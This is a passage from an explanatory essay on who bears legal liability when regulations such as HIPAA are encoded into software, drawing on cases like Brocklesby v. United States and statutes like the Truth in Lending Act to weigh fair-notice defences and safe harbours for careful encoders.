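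The nearest existing equivalent is the use of government websites and chatbots to answer legal questions automatically. "Automated Legal Guidance", a 2020 article by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, describes tools such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a taxpayer a series of questions and gives a personalised answer. These tools present complicated law as if it were simple, and their answers sometimes depart from it. The answers do not bind the IRS, so a taxpayer who follows a wrong one can still owe the tax and may face a penalty. Blank and Osofsky consider this unfair because wealthier taxpayers can pay for professional advice that offers some protection against penalties. Free official code could create a similar divide in healthcare, with small clinics depending on it while large hospitals pay lawyers to check it.

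An organisation that relied on a regulator's encoding can still avoid a penalty. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule but cancelled the fine because the company had not had fair notice of that reading. If HHS published an encoding that allowed a call and then penalised a hospital for making it, the hospital would have a strong fair notice argument against the penalty, though it would still have to stop making such calls.

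Congress can also protect reliance directly. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act, an employer does not owe unpaid minimum wages or overtime if it relied in good faith on a written interpretation from the responsible official at the Department of Labor. This holds even if a court later rejects the interpretation. HIPAA has no comparable defence for a hospital that relies on official code.

Code from an industry body gives a firm less protection than code from the regulator, because the body cannot speak for the regulator. The code's widespread use may help show that the firm acted reasonably, but the firm would also have to show that it checked the code against its own circumstances.

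The publisher will seldom have to pay. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims against the US government for misrepresentation, and the FCA is generally immune from damages unless it acts in bad faith. The EU's product liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such code into a product it sells can be liable for the code's defects, even if it copied the code exactly.

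*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), an American case about flight charts, reached a similar result. A cargo plane had crashed in Alaska while its crew was using a chart published by the company Jeppesen. Jeppesen argued that the chart accurately reproduced a landing procedure designed by the government, but a federal appeals court held it liable for selling a defective product. Six years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product, although readers had become seriously ill after relying on it. The court distinguished books of ideas from technical tools such as charts, and suggested that software might belong with the charts. A rule pack resembles a chart more than a book, since its user follows it without interpreting it. Both cases involved physical injury, so they offer little support to a bank that has only lost money.

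### Should careful encoding reduce the penalty?

Good faith already reduces some penalties. Under HIPAA, careful testing can keep a hospital's violation at the lowest level of fault, and prompt correction can eliminate the penalty. A 2021 law also requires HHS to consider whether an organisation followed recognised security practices for the previous 12 months. That law concerns cybersecurity, so a hospital could only argue by analogy that HHS should give similar credit for a well-tested encoding.

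How much care helps also depends on how the duty is worded. In 2021 a federal appeals court overturned a $4.3 million HIPAA penalty against a Texas cancer center that had lost unencrypted devices. The regulation required "a mechanism" for encrypting data, and the center had one, even though staff had not used it on every device. The minimum-necessary standard similarly requires reasonable efforts, so a tested gate could be evidence that the hospital complied. But the rule on psychotherapy notes requires an authorization, so a hospital that opens the notes without one has broken the rule however carefully it encoded the exception.

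A safe harbour would go further and protect any firm that met certain conditions, such as independent legal review, test cases and a record of each interpretation. Its supporters could argue that firms can't avoid every mistake when encoding an ambiguous regulation, so punishing the careful ones achieves little. Protection would also encourage firms to record their doubts and report errors, because they would worry less about creating evidence against themselves. Ohio does something similar for data breaches, giving a business a defence to some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework.

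The main objection, as the Ohio law illustrates, is that the people whose data leaked may have to bear the loss. Firms could also meet the conditions on paper without checking much, as Knight Capital did when it certified its trading controls. Regulators would need a reliable test of whether an encoding matches the law, which most existing benchmarks do not provide.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which mistakes to protect. The Truth in Lending Act, which regulates how American lenders describe loans, excuses an unintentional error if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it. The Act lists programming errors among its examples but excludes errors of legal judgment. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), the Supreme Court similarly refused to excuse a debt collector's misreading of the debt-collection statute. Under this approach, a firm could be excused for confusing dollars with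 cents, but not for misreading the psychotherapy exception. A safe harbour with the same limit would not cover many of the errors that firms fear most. To benefit from it, a firm would need to record its legal interpretation separately from its code, so that a regulator could tell which of the two was wrong.

The best compromise is probably to reduce penalties for careful firms, leave compensation unchanged, and require a quick correction. HIPAA's 30-day defence comes close to this. But it doesn't require the hospital to tell the vendor about the error, so other hospitals that bought the same pack could keep running the faulty rule.
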